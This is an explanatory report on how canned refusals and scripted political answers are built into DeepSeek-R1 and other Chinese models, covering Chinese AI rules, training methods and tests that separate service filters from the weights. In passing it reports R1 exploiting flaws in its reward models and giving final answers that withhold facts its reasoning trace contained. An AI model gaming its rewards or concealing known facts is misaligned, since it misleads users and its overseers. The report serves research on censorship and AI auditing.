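# How canned refusals are layered onto open-weight reasoning models, and how they are bypassed

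## What a canned refusal is and where it can sit in an AI system

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working before it answers. It is also an open-weight model, meaning anyone with enough computing power can download its trained parameters (the weights), run them and alter them. On certain political subjects, R1 gives a canned refusal or a scripted answer instead of a real answer. A canned refusal declines the question in nearly the same words whatever its details, while a scripted answer is a fluent stock statement of an official position. Alibaba's Qwen models and other Chinese open-weight models often do much the same, and models from many countries give canned refusals when a user asks for help with, for example, a cyberattack.

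Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* reports that DeepSeek released the model on 20 January and that Chinese law requires AI platforms to build the Communist Party's censorship into their models. Users encountered this censorship within days. For Hong Kong Free Press' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025), reporters asked the DeepSeek app about the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square, which the Chinese army ended by killing hundreds and perhaps thousands of people. The app replied only, "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." When they asked whether Taiwan is a country, it gave a short speech about "China's sacred territory". In *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, a report for Fortune, Meyer (2025) described the app typing out an account of the massacre, then deleting it and replacing it with the same "beyond my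 current scope" line.

Meyer then tried a version of R1 on a laptop, and it discussed the massacre and the repression of the Uyghurs. It also gave information about Xi Jinping but would not address whether he had done anything bad, although it addressed the same question about Donald Trump. Others reported similar results, and many concluded that the restriction was in the app and its Chinese servers, and that a downloaded model would not have it. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) quotes a Silicon Valley chief executive who saw nothing worse in DeepSeek than "half-baked PRC censorship."

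Other tests suggested the opposite. In *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, Webster put 1,360 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to R1 and counted about 85% as censored. The questions went through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to companies that host the model. China Media Project found that even "uncensored" copies, which volunteers had modified and posted online, kept to the official line on Taiwan and the 2008 Sichuan earthquake.

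This disagreement arose partly because people used the name "DeepSeek" for different models. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a laptop, so people who ran "DeepSeek" at home were mostly running a distilled model, a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger one. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company's own paper, reports that the eight-billion-parameter version started as Llama 3.1, a model by the American company Meta, and was then trained for two or three passes over some 800,000 examples. Meyer's laptop test therefore shows rather little about R1 itself. Webster's test used OpenRouter, which can pass requests to DeepSeek's own servers, so its results may reflect the filters there as well as the model's own behavior.

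### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) writes this step as x<sub>t+1</sub> ~ y<sub>t</sub>, where y<sub>t</sub> is the distribution the model computes from tokens x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>t</sub>. Inside the model, the text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer represents it as a new list of numbers, called activations.

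The weights get their values in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1 was built from, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. A model at this stage continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently answer questions or decline them. Post-training teaches it how to respond and what to decline. This phase usually combines supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, with reinforcement learning, in which the model's own responses are scored and it is trained to make high-scoring ones more likely.

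Reinforcement learning rewarded R1 partly for putting its reasoning between an opening and a closing "think" marker and its answer after the closing one. The text between the markers is the reasoning trace, and the text after them is the final answer meant for the user. DeepSeek's app shows the trace in light grey. Together AI, a company that hosts a current DeepSeek model, returns the two in separate data fields.

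All this makes them look like the work of two components, a thinker and a spokesman. The separation is only packaging. One set of weights produces the whole response from left to right, and the closing marker is part of the same stream. If q stands for the question, r for the trace and a for the answer, the probability of a complete response is

P(r, a | q) = P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

The model uses the reasoning trace as context when it generates the answer. The trace can influence the answer, but the answer doesn't have to follow from it. Post-training can make a refusal likely even after a trace full of correct facts. When the trace is empty, the answer depends on the question alone.

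### Where a restriction can sit

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) lists four levels at which someone can restrict a model's output: the training data, the training itself, the prompt, and the guardrails around the model.

If a developer removes a subject from the pre-training text, the model will have little to say about it, and if the developer keeps only the official accounts, the model will learn only those. This can also happen unintentionally. Noels and colleagues cite earlier work in which even Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese. Outsiders can check little of this for DeepSeek, which scores zero for disclosing its public data sources in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. However, missing data cannot fully explain the Tiananmen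 refusals, because Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, got R1 to write a detailed account of the protests, including the demands of the students and workers, the martial law and the use of the army.

In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of the restricted response or rewards the model for producing it. Guo and colleagues describe a safety reward model, a scoring program that they trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The method doesn't depend on what the labels cover, so examples of official statements about Taiwan could teach a model a scripted answer in the same way that examples about explosives teach it to refuse.

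The host can also put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question. The model processes these as ordinary tokens, and its weights don't change. DeepSeek advises people who run R1 themselves not to use a system prompt, so a copy set up as the company recommends has no such instructions.

The last place is the service filter, software outside the model that the hosting company uses to block or delete questions or answers. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek's filter checks the user's question against a list of keywords after each exchange. If one matches, the filter sends the exchange to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with a set of written safety standards. It then uses the resulting assessment to decide whether to retract the exchange, without using R1's weights.

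Anyone who downloads the weights gets the effects of both the training data and post-training, mixed together in the same numbers. The host's instructions and the service filter stay on the host's machines. But another company that hosts R1 may add its own instructions and filter, and Guo and colleagues recommend that it build a filter, so a copy that runs outside DeepSeek's servers may still be filtered.

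### What a restricted response looks like

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studies the downloadable version of R1 and describes it as the first model, to the researchers' knowledge, to carry political restrictions of this kind into private use. In all the restricted responses the paper describes, R1 skips its reasoning and leaves nothing between the think markers. When asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, for example, R1 opened and closed the markers, then wrote "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question."

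Skipped reasoning can also lead to a scripted answer, which is much more common in their collection. When asked about the background of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 again left the trace empty, then wrote a paragraph on the unity of the Chinese nation and the certainty of reunification, with no history of the movement. Such scripts barely change between attempts. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, an account of tests on Chinese chatbots, reports that DeepSeek twice answered a question about the imprisoned journalist Zhang Zhan with nearly the same text, without naming her either time.

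DeepSeek has partly acknowledged the empty traces. In *Update README.md*, a change to the company's instructions for the model, msr2000 warns that R1 models tend to bypass thinking on "certain queries" and treats this as a performance problem, but does not specify which queries. Cyberey and Evans call the pattern "thought suppression", as does *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). The term implies that there was a thought to suppress, but only an empty trace is visible.

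A refusal can also follow a full trace. When Cyberey and Evans gave harmful requests to models distilled from R1, they found traces that included reasoning that the request might violate guidelines and should be declined, followed by a refusal. In a case China Media Project describes, the answer differed from the trace. R1 was asked, in Chinese, how many schoolchildren had died in badly built schools in the 2008 earthquake. Its trace included an official figure of about 5,000, the dispute over that figure, and the need to avoid "negative comments about the government". The final answer gave no number, praised the relief effort, and described the official statistics as scientifically rigorous. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, documents sensitive terms that appear in the trace but not in the answer on many other topics.

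In the deletion that Meyer saw, by contrast, the model had already produced a substantive answer, and something outside the output stream removed it. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) investigates how Chinese chatbot services do this. Slides from the Censored Planet lab show an answer about surveillance cameras in Chinese cities arriving piece by piece until an inspection error cuts it off.

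A user who sees only the finished message may be unable to tell which of these things happened, and the wording is a poor guide. Noels and colleagues call a refusal canned when the exact text recurs across many different questions. They assume that canned refusals come from a moderation rule outside the model and that more varied refusals come from its fine-tuning. That assumption is reasonable for most chat services, but it doesn't hold for the stock sentences that Naseh and colleagues collected from R1, which the model itself produced.

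### Safety or censorship

Researchers disagree about what to call these restrictions. Cyberey and Evans point out that safety training and censorship both aim to keep a model from producing what its trainer does not want, and that people use the word "censorship" when they find the restriction undesirable. They apply the word to every such restriction and say they do not mean it as a judgment. There is a good case for this usage, because every provider answers to some laws and values, and the written standards in DeepSeek's filter list compliance with local policies and laws alongside weapons, self-harm and privacy.

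The argument for keeping the words separate is that the refusals benefit different people. Refusing to explain how to attack a computer network protects the people who would be attacked, while refusing to discuss 1989 protects a government from scrutiny of its own history. Cyberey and Evans acknowledge this difference in their ethics statement, where they say that evading a restriction can look good if the restriction shielded an authoritarian government from its citizens, and evil if it kept the model from harmful uses.

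People who want to count cases of censorship need a more precise definition, and they have chosen different ones. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) defines censorship as the subset of refusals explained by political sensitivity, and excludes slanted or selective answers. That definition would exclude most of R1's scripted answers, which seems a serious loss. Noels and colleagues count omissions as "soft" censorship, alongside the "hard" kind, and do not require intent because outsiders can seldom establish it.

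Naseh and colleagues call a restriction "global" if other companies' models share it and "local" if only R1 has it. They found that o3-mini-high, a model by the American company OpenAI, also refused about 83% of Webster's questions, many of which were requests for harmful help with a Chinese setting. Webster's figure of 85% therefore mixes political restrictions with ordinary safety restrictions. A weakness of the comparison with other models is that the three models Naseh and colleagues used to filter their own questions all come from American companies, so any political subject that one of them flagged as unsafe would count as global.

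### What remains to settle

The dispute of January 2025 was over whether the refusals came from DeepSeek's weights or from the service around them. Settling it requires testing the same full-size weights with and without that service. If part of the behaviour is in the weights, the next question is whether the answer depends on the reasoning printed above it, or whether a refusal is already likely before the reasoning begins. It also matters whether the facts are missing from the model or present but withheld, because that limits what anyone can recover. Since the weights are public and can be altered, a further question is how much alteration the restriction survives, and whether the altered model then gives a straight answer or, like the "uncensored" copies that China Media Project tried, repeats the official line without refusing.

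## What laws and developers' papers say about how the behaviour is installed

Chinese rules require companies to control what a public chatbot writes about politics, and a technical standard sets a test with pass marks for this. Developers' papers describe training methods that could make a model pass such a test. But neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has published the political examples it trained on, so the link between the rules and a refusal in R1's weights is an inference, though a fairly strong one.

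### The Interim Measures of 2023

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image, promotes separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. Other clauses address discrimination, intellectual property and privacy, and one requires providers to make their output more accurate and reliable.

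Article 4 names no event, person or place, so a company has to judge for itself whether a factual question about Tiananmen Square could elicit banned content. It also lets the company choose how to prevent such content. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, report it to the regulator, and correct the fault by measures that include further training of the model, so the duty can extend to the weights.

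Article 2 limits the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Services that can shape public opinion must also go through a security assessment and file with the regulator. Digital Policy Alert counts 796 that had completed the filing by 28 February 2026.

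### A test with pass marks

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) supplied a way to measure compliance, which the Measures lack. It requires companies to run a set of tests and submit the results when they file a service. TC260 is China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, and its document was current when DeepSeek released R1. The document's successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and was published as the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Alibaba Cloud helped draft both documents, and DeepSeek helped draft the later one.

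Both documents list 31 risks. Eight of them come under violations of "socialist core values" and follow the list in Article 4 closely, and nine concern discrimination. The provider writes banks of test questions around these risks and tests the model on random samples. The figures are the same in both versions:

| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
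|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused | 15 refused |
| Content the model generates | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% free of the 31 risks | 100 with a listed risk |

The smallest permitted bank of questions that a model should refuse has 500 questions. At least 20 must cover each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, or 340 in total, and the company can distribute the other 160 as it likes. The assessor then draws 300 questions, and the model must refuse at least 285 of them. A model that answers 15 or fewer of the 500 will always pass. One that answers 25, a refusal rate of exactly 95%, will pass only about 58% of the time, because the sample may include more than 15 of those 25. A company that wants to be sure of passing therefore needs a refusal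 rate of about 97%.

A canned refusal is an easy way to pass the refusal test, because any assessor can recognise it and a computer can count it by matching the text. It also passes the test of generated content, since it contains none of the 31 risks. But if a refusal is more considerate, explaining the sensitivity and offering some background, the assessor may count it as an answer, or the background may include a banned claim. TC260 also has companies check outputs against a library of at least 10,000 keywords, and a refusal that names its subject may match one of them.

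Using a fixed refusal also saves on labour. Both documents require at least one reviewer to approve each item of safety training data. If a company wrote a separate answer to each of 500 questions, reviewers would have to check 500 political texts, plus more each month as the company updated the question bank. With a fixed refusal, they check one sentence and a list of questions.

A model that refused every question about China would fail badly, because the bank of questions it must not refuse has to include at least 20 on each of 13 subjects, among them China's political system, history, ethnic groups, image and "heroic martyrs". The safe response to these questions is a scripted one, which counts as an answer and carries little risk of banned content because it repeats the official position. Together, the two banks would therefore reward the mixture of canned refusals on some subjects and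 official statements on others that Naseh and colleagues found in R1. This is an interpretation of the incentives, and neither document mentions fixed wording or scripts.

Neither document lists specific questions for either bank. The main text of the 2025 standard tells providers to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to induce illegal content, and to answer all others. Under that wording, a model should answer a neutral question about what happened in Beijing in June 1989, and history is on the list of subjects it must not refuse. Companies evidently treat the question as one to refuse. They may be cautious, or officials may have given them guidance that is not in the published text.

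It is also uncertain how hard the test is in practice. A provider can assess itself, and TC260 lets it report that it meets the requirements only in part, with an explanation. The 2025 version moved the 95% and 5% figures to an appendix marked "for reference" but kept the 90% mark for generated content in the main text. The standard's English translators at Georgetown University say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter provisions are, given the competition among Chinese AI companies.

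### Why a filter is not enough to pass

Both documents make it difficult for a company to leave the model unchanged and rely on a service filter, because they define model-generated content as the model's original output, before any further processing. If an assessor follows this definition, deleting a bad answer after the model has produced it doesn't help the company reach the 90% mark, so the company has to change what the model writes. A hidden system prompt could do some of this, but the documents point to training. TC260 tells providers to fix problems they find in a running service by "targeted instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning". The 2025 standard suggests building a bank of questions that provoke risky output, using it to optimise the model, and then testing again. A company that does this trains on questions much like those in its test.

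Companies must also filter users' questions with keywords, classifiers or similar tools. Under the 2024 document, they must take measures such as suspending the service for a user who enters illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day. The rules therefore describe a layered system, with trained behaviour in the model and software around it.

The rules also cover pre-training data. A company must reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", and in a manual check of at least 4,000 items of training data, at least 96% must be clean. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, the few per cent that these thresholds allow is enough to teach a model what happened in 1989, which is consistent with the detailed account that Rager and Bau got from R1.

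Neither document mentions reasoning traces, but an assessor could count them because the model outputs them directly. A model that listed the facts about the protests in its trace and then refused would pass the refusal test but might fail the content test, while a model that refused with an empty trace would pass both.

### Weights that leave China

The Interim Measures do not mention model weights. On a plain reading, a company that posts a model for people abroad to download is not offering a service to the mainland public, and neither is a German firm that runs the model for German customers. The 2025 standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface, and a downloadable file is not an interface of either kind.

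DeepSeek's app in China is a regulated service, however. If the company uses the same weights for the app and the public release, people abroad get whatever it trained in for the regulator. The Measures don't stop it from training a second, unrestricted version for export, but this would take more training and testing, and would have little appeal for a company that depends on the government's goodwill. Chinese customers are another reason to release the compliant version. TC260 required any company that built a service on someone else's foundation model to choose one that had been through the filing, though the chapter on models in the 2025 standard has no such clause.

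The later standard covers models that run on a user's own device. The provider must install a security module that checks the output against a keyword library and updates the library whenever the device is online. A file of weights alone does not include this module.

Graham Webster (not the Webster who tested R1) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Chinese models have "some degree of political discipline built into the weights". He cites this discipline and surveillance of the Chinese internet as reasons officials have tolerated open releases, but gives no evidence about how the discipline got into the weights. He also notes that China's rules are most developed for services hosted inside the country, and thinks Beijing has not settled how to balance openness against control.

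The government has since begun to regulate the export of models. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export the state bans or restricts. Their notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (MOFCOM, 2026), invited comments until 15 November. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the notice appeared, but the notice leaves out technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that open-source releases would get licences more or less automatically, and that offering a restricted model through an app or a programming interface would not count as exporting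 it.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites an account linked to the state broadcaster, which reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. The account gave thresholds for large models: more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a ranking among the world's ten most capable. The draft would also ban the export of models trained on what China classifies as "core data".

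These are controls on technology and data. The registration covers the two parties, the destination, the technology, its use and the price, but includes no test of what the model refuses. By comparison, the content rules have hardly changed in 2026. Digital Policy Alert records separate measures for AI services that imitate human companions, in force since 15 July, but the question banks and pass marks are still those of the 2025 standard.

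### How post-training can produce a canned refusal

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, the company attaches the response it wants to each sensitive question. For a question q and a target response of T tokens y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>T</sub>, training reduces the next-token loss

L = − Σ<sub>t=1…T</sub> log P(y<sub>t</sub> | q, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

The loss is large when the model gives the target tokens low probability, and it approaches zero as those probabilities approach one. Each training step changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

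Suppose every target is "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question," which is about ten tokens. If the model starts by giving each token a probability of 0.5, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1%, and the loss is 6.9. From the second token on, the preceding words of the response are the same in every example, whatever the question was, so those nine probabilities soon get close to one. The model then only has to learn when to produce the first token. If the first token's probability reaches 0.95 and the others reach 0.999, the model gives the full sentence about 94% of the time, and the loss is 0.06.

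Training a model to give 500 different, careful answers is much harder than training it to repeat one canned refusal, because each answer contains its own facts and the examples reinforce one another less. A refusal therefore needs comparatively little data, as experiments with small training sets also indicate. The developer has to include ordinary questions with ordinary answers, or the refusal will spread to subjects the model should discuss.

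In a reasoning model, the training target includes the reasoning trace. If the examples for sensitive questions have nothing between the think markers, the model learns to write the closing marker immediately after the opening one. Like the first word of the refusal, this is a single, repeated prediction and just as easy to learn, so the model needs no special mechanism to skip its reasoning.

Preference training uses comparisons instead of model answers. Annotators, or another AI model, mark which of two responses is better. The company then trains a reward model R by reducing

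L = − log σ(R(q, y<sup>+</sup>) − R(q, y<sup>−</sup>))

where y<sup>+</sup> is the preferred response, y<sup>−</sup> is the other one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response gets the higher score. If annotators consistently prefer an official statement on Taiwan to a neutral history, the reward model learns to score the statement higher, and the company can then train the language model against those scores. This suits scripted answers, since it can teach a tone and a point of view without giving exact words.

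Reinforcement learning applies the scores. DeepSeek's method samples a group of responses to the same question, usually 16, and compares each score with the group's average:

A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − mean(R)) / std(R)

Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four of the 16 responses to a question about 1989 are refusals that score 1, and the other 12 discuss the subject and score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each refusal then gets an A of about +1.7 and each discussion about −0.6. Over many such steps, refusals become more common until all 16 responses are refusals. Every A is then zero, and the model learns nothing more from the question.

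If training scores only the final answer, a refusal earns the same score whether the trace before it is full or empty, so the trace can still set out facts that the answer withholds. If the score covers the whole output, forbidden facts in the trace lower it, and the model can raise its score by leaving them out or writing no trace at all.

### What DeepSeek discloses

Guo and colleagues describe four stages after pre-training. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks. Next, it fine-tuned the model again on the 800,000 examples that it later used for the distilled models. About 600,000 of these examples involved reasoning, and 200,000 covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks. Finally, it ran another round of reinforcement learning that added scores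 for helpfulness and harmlessness.

For R1's general training examples, DeepSeek reused part of the fine-tuning data of DeepSeek-V3, a model that answers without a separate reasoning trace. It had V3 write reasoning for certain tasks but not for simple messages such as "hello", so some of R1's training examples contained no reasoning. If V3's data included canned political refusals, and DeepSeek treated them like the greetings, R1 would have learned the pattern that Naseh and colleagues recorded. DeepSeek does not say whether this happened.

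In the last stage, the helpfulness score covered only the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the harmlessness score also covered the reasoning trace. Each general prompt belonged to either a helpfulness set or a safety set and was scored only on that criterion, so a stock refusal to a safety prompt was not penalised for being unhelpful. The safety reward model rated each response as safe or unsafe without comparing it with alternatives, so there was no reason for a stock refusal to score below an equally safe informative answer.

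All of this would favour an empty trace and a canned refusal if the annotators labelled candid political answers as unsafe. It fits less well with the 2008 earthquake case, in which R1 included the disputed death toll in its trace but not in its answer. Part of the reason may be that DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because with longer use the model began to exploit flaws in the scoring.

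The first version of the R1 paper, from January 2025, contains the most direct admission that safety training made a model refuse factual questions it could have answered. R1 had scored lower than V3 on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of 3,000 short factual questions in Chinese. DeepSeek attributed this mainly to R1's tendency to refuse certain questions after the safety training, and said that R1 would otherwise have got more than 70% right. It got 63.7%, so by DeepSeek's account the refusals lowered the score by at least six percentage points, or about 190 questions. The safety training used reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. DeepSeek did not list the refused questions, so it is unclear whether they were political.

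The version published in *Nature* in September 2025 adds a safety evaluation. DeepSeek rates the model alone as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and as considerably safer with the company's external filter. It therefore recommends that other hosts build a similar filter, and evidently regards the trained behaviour as incomplete without one. The results cover safety in general and include no refusal rate for Chinese political subjects.

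### Refusals that consult a policy

*Deliberative Alignment*, a December 2024 paper by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, describes a different approach to safety refusals, which OpenAI used for its early reasoning models. The researchers wanted the model to learn the text of the safety policy and apply it in its reasoning. They gave a model with no safety training a request together with the relevant policy, and had it reason about what the policy required. A second model, which also had the policy, graded the results, and the researchers kept the best. They then deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. Without the policy in the prompt, the model could reproduce this reasoning only by storing the policy's content in its weights.

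The researchers then ran a round of reinforcement learning with a grader that again had the policy but this time did not see the trace. They worried that scoring the reasoning directly would teach the model to write reasoning that looked good and concealed what it was doing. DeepSeek did include the reasoning when it scored harmlessness.

The paper's main example is a request, written in a simple cipher, for a way to take payments that the police could not trace. In its reasoning trace, the model deciphers the message, identifies what the user wants, cites the policy and concludes that it should refuse. Its final answer is "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." This wording is as canned as any refusal from R1, but the trace shows which rule applied and why.

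OpenAI used the same method for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the open-weight reasoning models it released in August 2025. The model card reports that OpenAI put no direct optimisation pressure on the models' reasoning traces, and warns developers that the traces may therefore contain material that OpenAI's policies would not allow in an answer. These models show that a company can release weights with trained refusals and still leave the reasoning visible.

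The comparison has limits. OpenAI's policies in this work cover matters such as crime, self-harm and extremism, and a company can openly state its reasons for those refusals. A trace that cited an instruction to protect China's image would itself be embarrassing, and might fail a test under the Chinese standard. OpenAI also trained its models to imitate traces that cite the policy, so the citation in a given trace is partly a result of that training and does not prove that the reasoning caused the refusal.

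### The missing link

A Chinese company that followed the standards would already have records showing how its model's refusals were installed. Under the 2025 standard, assessors inspect the company's training records, including those for safety optimisation and the related test results. The standard also recommends that companies store safety data separately from other data. DeepSeek has published the size of its safety dataset and the labels it used, but not the prompts or responses, so outsiders cannot check how many of the 106,000 prompts concerned politics, which bank a question about Tiananmen Square belonged to, or whether anyone at the company wrote R1's stock sentences.

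Some of the behaviour could therefore have other causes, such as official phrasing in the pre-training text or refusals copied from V3. These explanations are less convincing for the empty traces. Ordinary web pages have no think markers, so the model must have learned to close them immediately on particular subjects during some stage of post-training, although its developers may not have made a deliberate decision about those subjects.

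DeepSeek also released R1-Zero, which it trained from the same base model as R1 but only with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Its training included no supervised examples and no safety reward. If R1-Zero discusses subjects that R1 refuses, R1's additional training is the likely cause of the refusals. Both models' weights are public, so anyone with the hardware can compare them without DeepSeek's records.

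## Tests that separate the service's filter from the downloaded model

Researchers can narrow down the source of a refusal by asking the same model the same question in several places, because the software around the weights differs in each. Besides the app, DeepSeek offers a programming interface that lets a customer's software send questions to the model directly.

| Where the model runs | Hidden instructions | Filter |
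|---|---|---|
| Official app or website | The developer's | The developer's |
| Official programming interface | The customer's, perhaps the developer's too | The developer's, perhaps a different one from the app's |
| Third-party host | The host's or the customer's | The host's, if it has one |
| Offline copy | The user's, if any | None, unless the user adds one |

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, used this idea in an early test. It tested copies of four Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face to avoid the keyword filters on the companies' own services.

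### One question in four places

Suppose a researcher asks an offline copy of R1 what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. If it refuses, the refusal comes from the weights, as long as the copy is the full R1 and not a distilled model, and the local software has added no instructions. The app may also have a filter, but the refusal doesn't depend on it.

If the offline copy, the third-party host and the API all answer, and only the official site refuses, the cause is on that site and could be a filter or the site's instructions to the model. The data sent to the browser can help show which. A model instructed to decline writes its refusal token by token, like any other answer, while a filter usually interrupts the model's output or prevents it from starting.

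If an answer appears and then vanishes, a filter that checks the output must have removed it, because neither the weights nor the instructions prevented the model from writing it.

One layer can also hide another. Suppose a filter blocks the question with probability a, the model declines a question that gets through with probability m, and a second filter deletes an answer with probability b. The user then gets no answer with probability

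1 − (1 − a)(1 − m)(1 − b)

Offline, a and b are zero, so the test measures m alone. If an app always blocks the question, a is 1 and the user never gets an answer, whatever the value of m, so testing only the app would not show whether the model would have refused too.

Answers also vary by chance, because the software picks tokens at random. If a model refuses a question 60% of the time both in the app and offline, there is a 24% chance that it will refuse once in the app and then answer once offline, which would look just like a filter. If the researcher asks five times in each place, the chance of five refusals in the app and five answers offline is below one in a thousand.

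### Answers that vanish

Within two weeks of R1's release, journalists saw DeepSeek's app delete its own answers. Meyer's article for Fortune (2025) describes this happening to answers about Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. The app displayed paragraphs on human rights violations in Xinjiang, then replaced them with the same stock line. The German broadcaster DW asked about Tiananmen in Chinese and in English. In both languages, the app began an answer and immediately replaced it with "Let's talk about something else."

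These reports show that the app had an output filter, but they don't fit easily with tests of the downloaded model, which wrote less freely on almost the same question. When Meyer asked the app about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the model wrote an answer before the filter deleted it. When Naseh and colleagues put almost the same question to the downloadable R1, it skipped its reasoning and refused.

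Random variation or a small difference in wording could explain this. The app may also have added text before the question, such as instructions or web search results. Naseh and colleagues found no sign of censorship when they had R1 summarise or translate sensitive articles, so if the app had supplied news pages about 1989, R1 might well have described their contents. DeepSeek could even have been running different weights. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a record of everything the app sent to the model, which only DeepSeek has.

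Even so, the answer to the January 2025 dispute is that R1 was restricted in both the app and the downloadable weights.

### Inside five chatbot services

In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues used a program to type questions into five Chinese services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. They decrypted the traffic between their browser and the companies' servers and compared it with what appeared on the page. They had worked with three specialists in Chinese censorship to write 80 questions likely to trigger it. They asked each question five times each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, with web search available, for a total of 1,200 attempts per service.

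The services send each response in small pieces, so the researchers could see when it was cut off. They recorded an input block if the service stopped before searching or answering, a search block if it stopped during or just after the search, and an output block if it had already sent part of the answer. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen label their blocks in the traffic. DeepSeek, for example, ends a normal answer with the code "stop" and a blocked one with a code that names a content filter. Doubao and Baidu-Chat send no such label, so the researchers combined other signs, such as a pop-up suggesting a new subject and a refusal that arrived in one piece.

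| Service | Blocked attempts | At input | Around the search | At output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 504 | 0.2% | 21.2% | 78.6% |
| Kimi | 384 | 15.6% | 31.5% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek | 230 | 34.8% | 3.0% | 62.2% |
| Qwen | 223 | 74.0% | 0% | 26.0% |
| Doubao | 62 | 88.7% | 0% | 11.3% |
| All five | 1,403 | 25.7% | 16.7% | 57.5% |

The paper gives most of these figures directly, and the rest follow from its other numbers. (One sentence calls DeepSeek's 143 output blocks input blocks, but 143 of 230 is 62.2%, the share the paper gives for output.) Altogether, filters stopped nearly a quarter of the 6,000 attempts, and more than half of those blocks came after the model had begun to answer. The questions were chosen to provoke censorship, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

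The input filters of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions on all five attempts. Output filters were less consistent. They removed an answer at least once for 349 questions, but did so every time for only 29 of them. Fixed filters would produce this pattern, because the question stays the same on each attempt while the model's answer varies. At input, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each blocked exactly the same questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English, which suggests separate lists for the two languages.

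The output filters could be crude. When asked who leads China, Qwen wrote that President Xi Jinping does, and the page then replaced the answer with a warning about "inappropriate content". The answer was correct and contained no criticism, so the filter was probably reacting to the name. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the interrupted answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so the browser had received almost the whole text before the page removed it. Baidu-Chat sent complete answers but sometimes displayed only a word or two.

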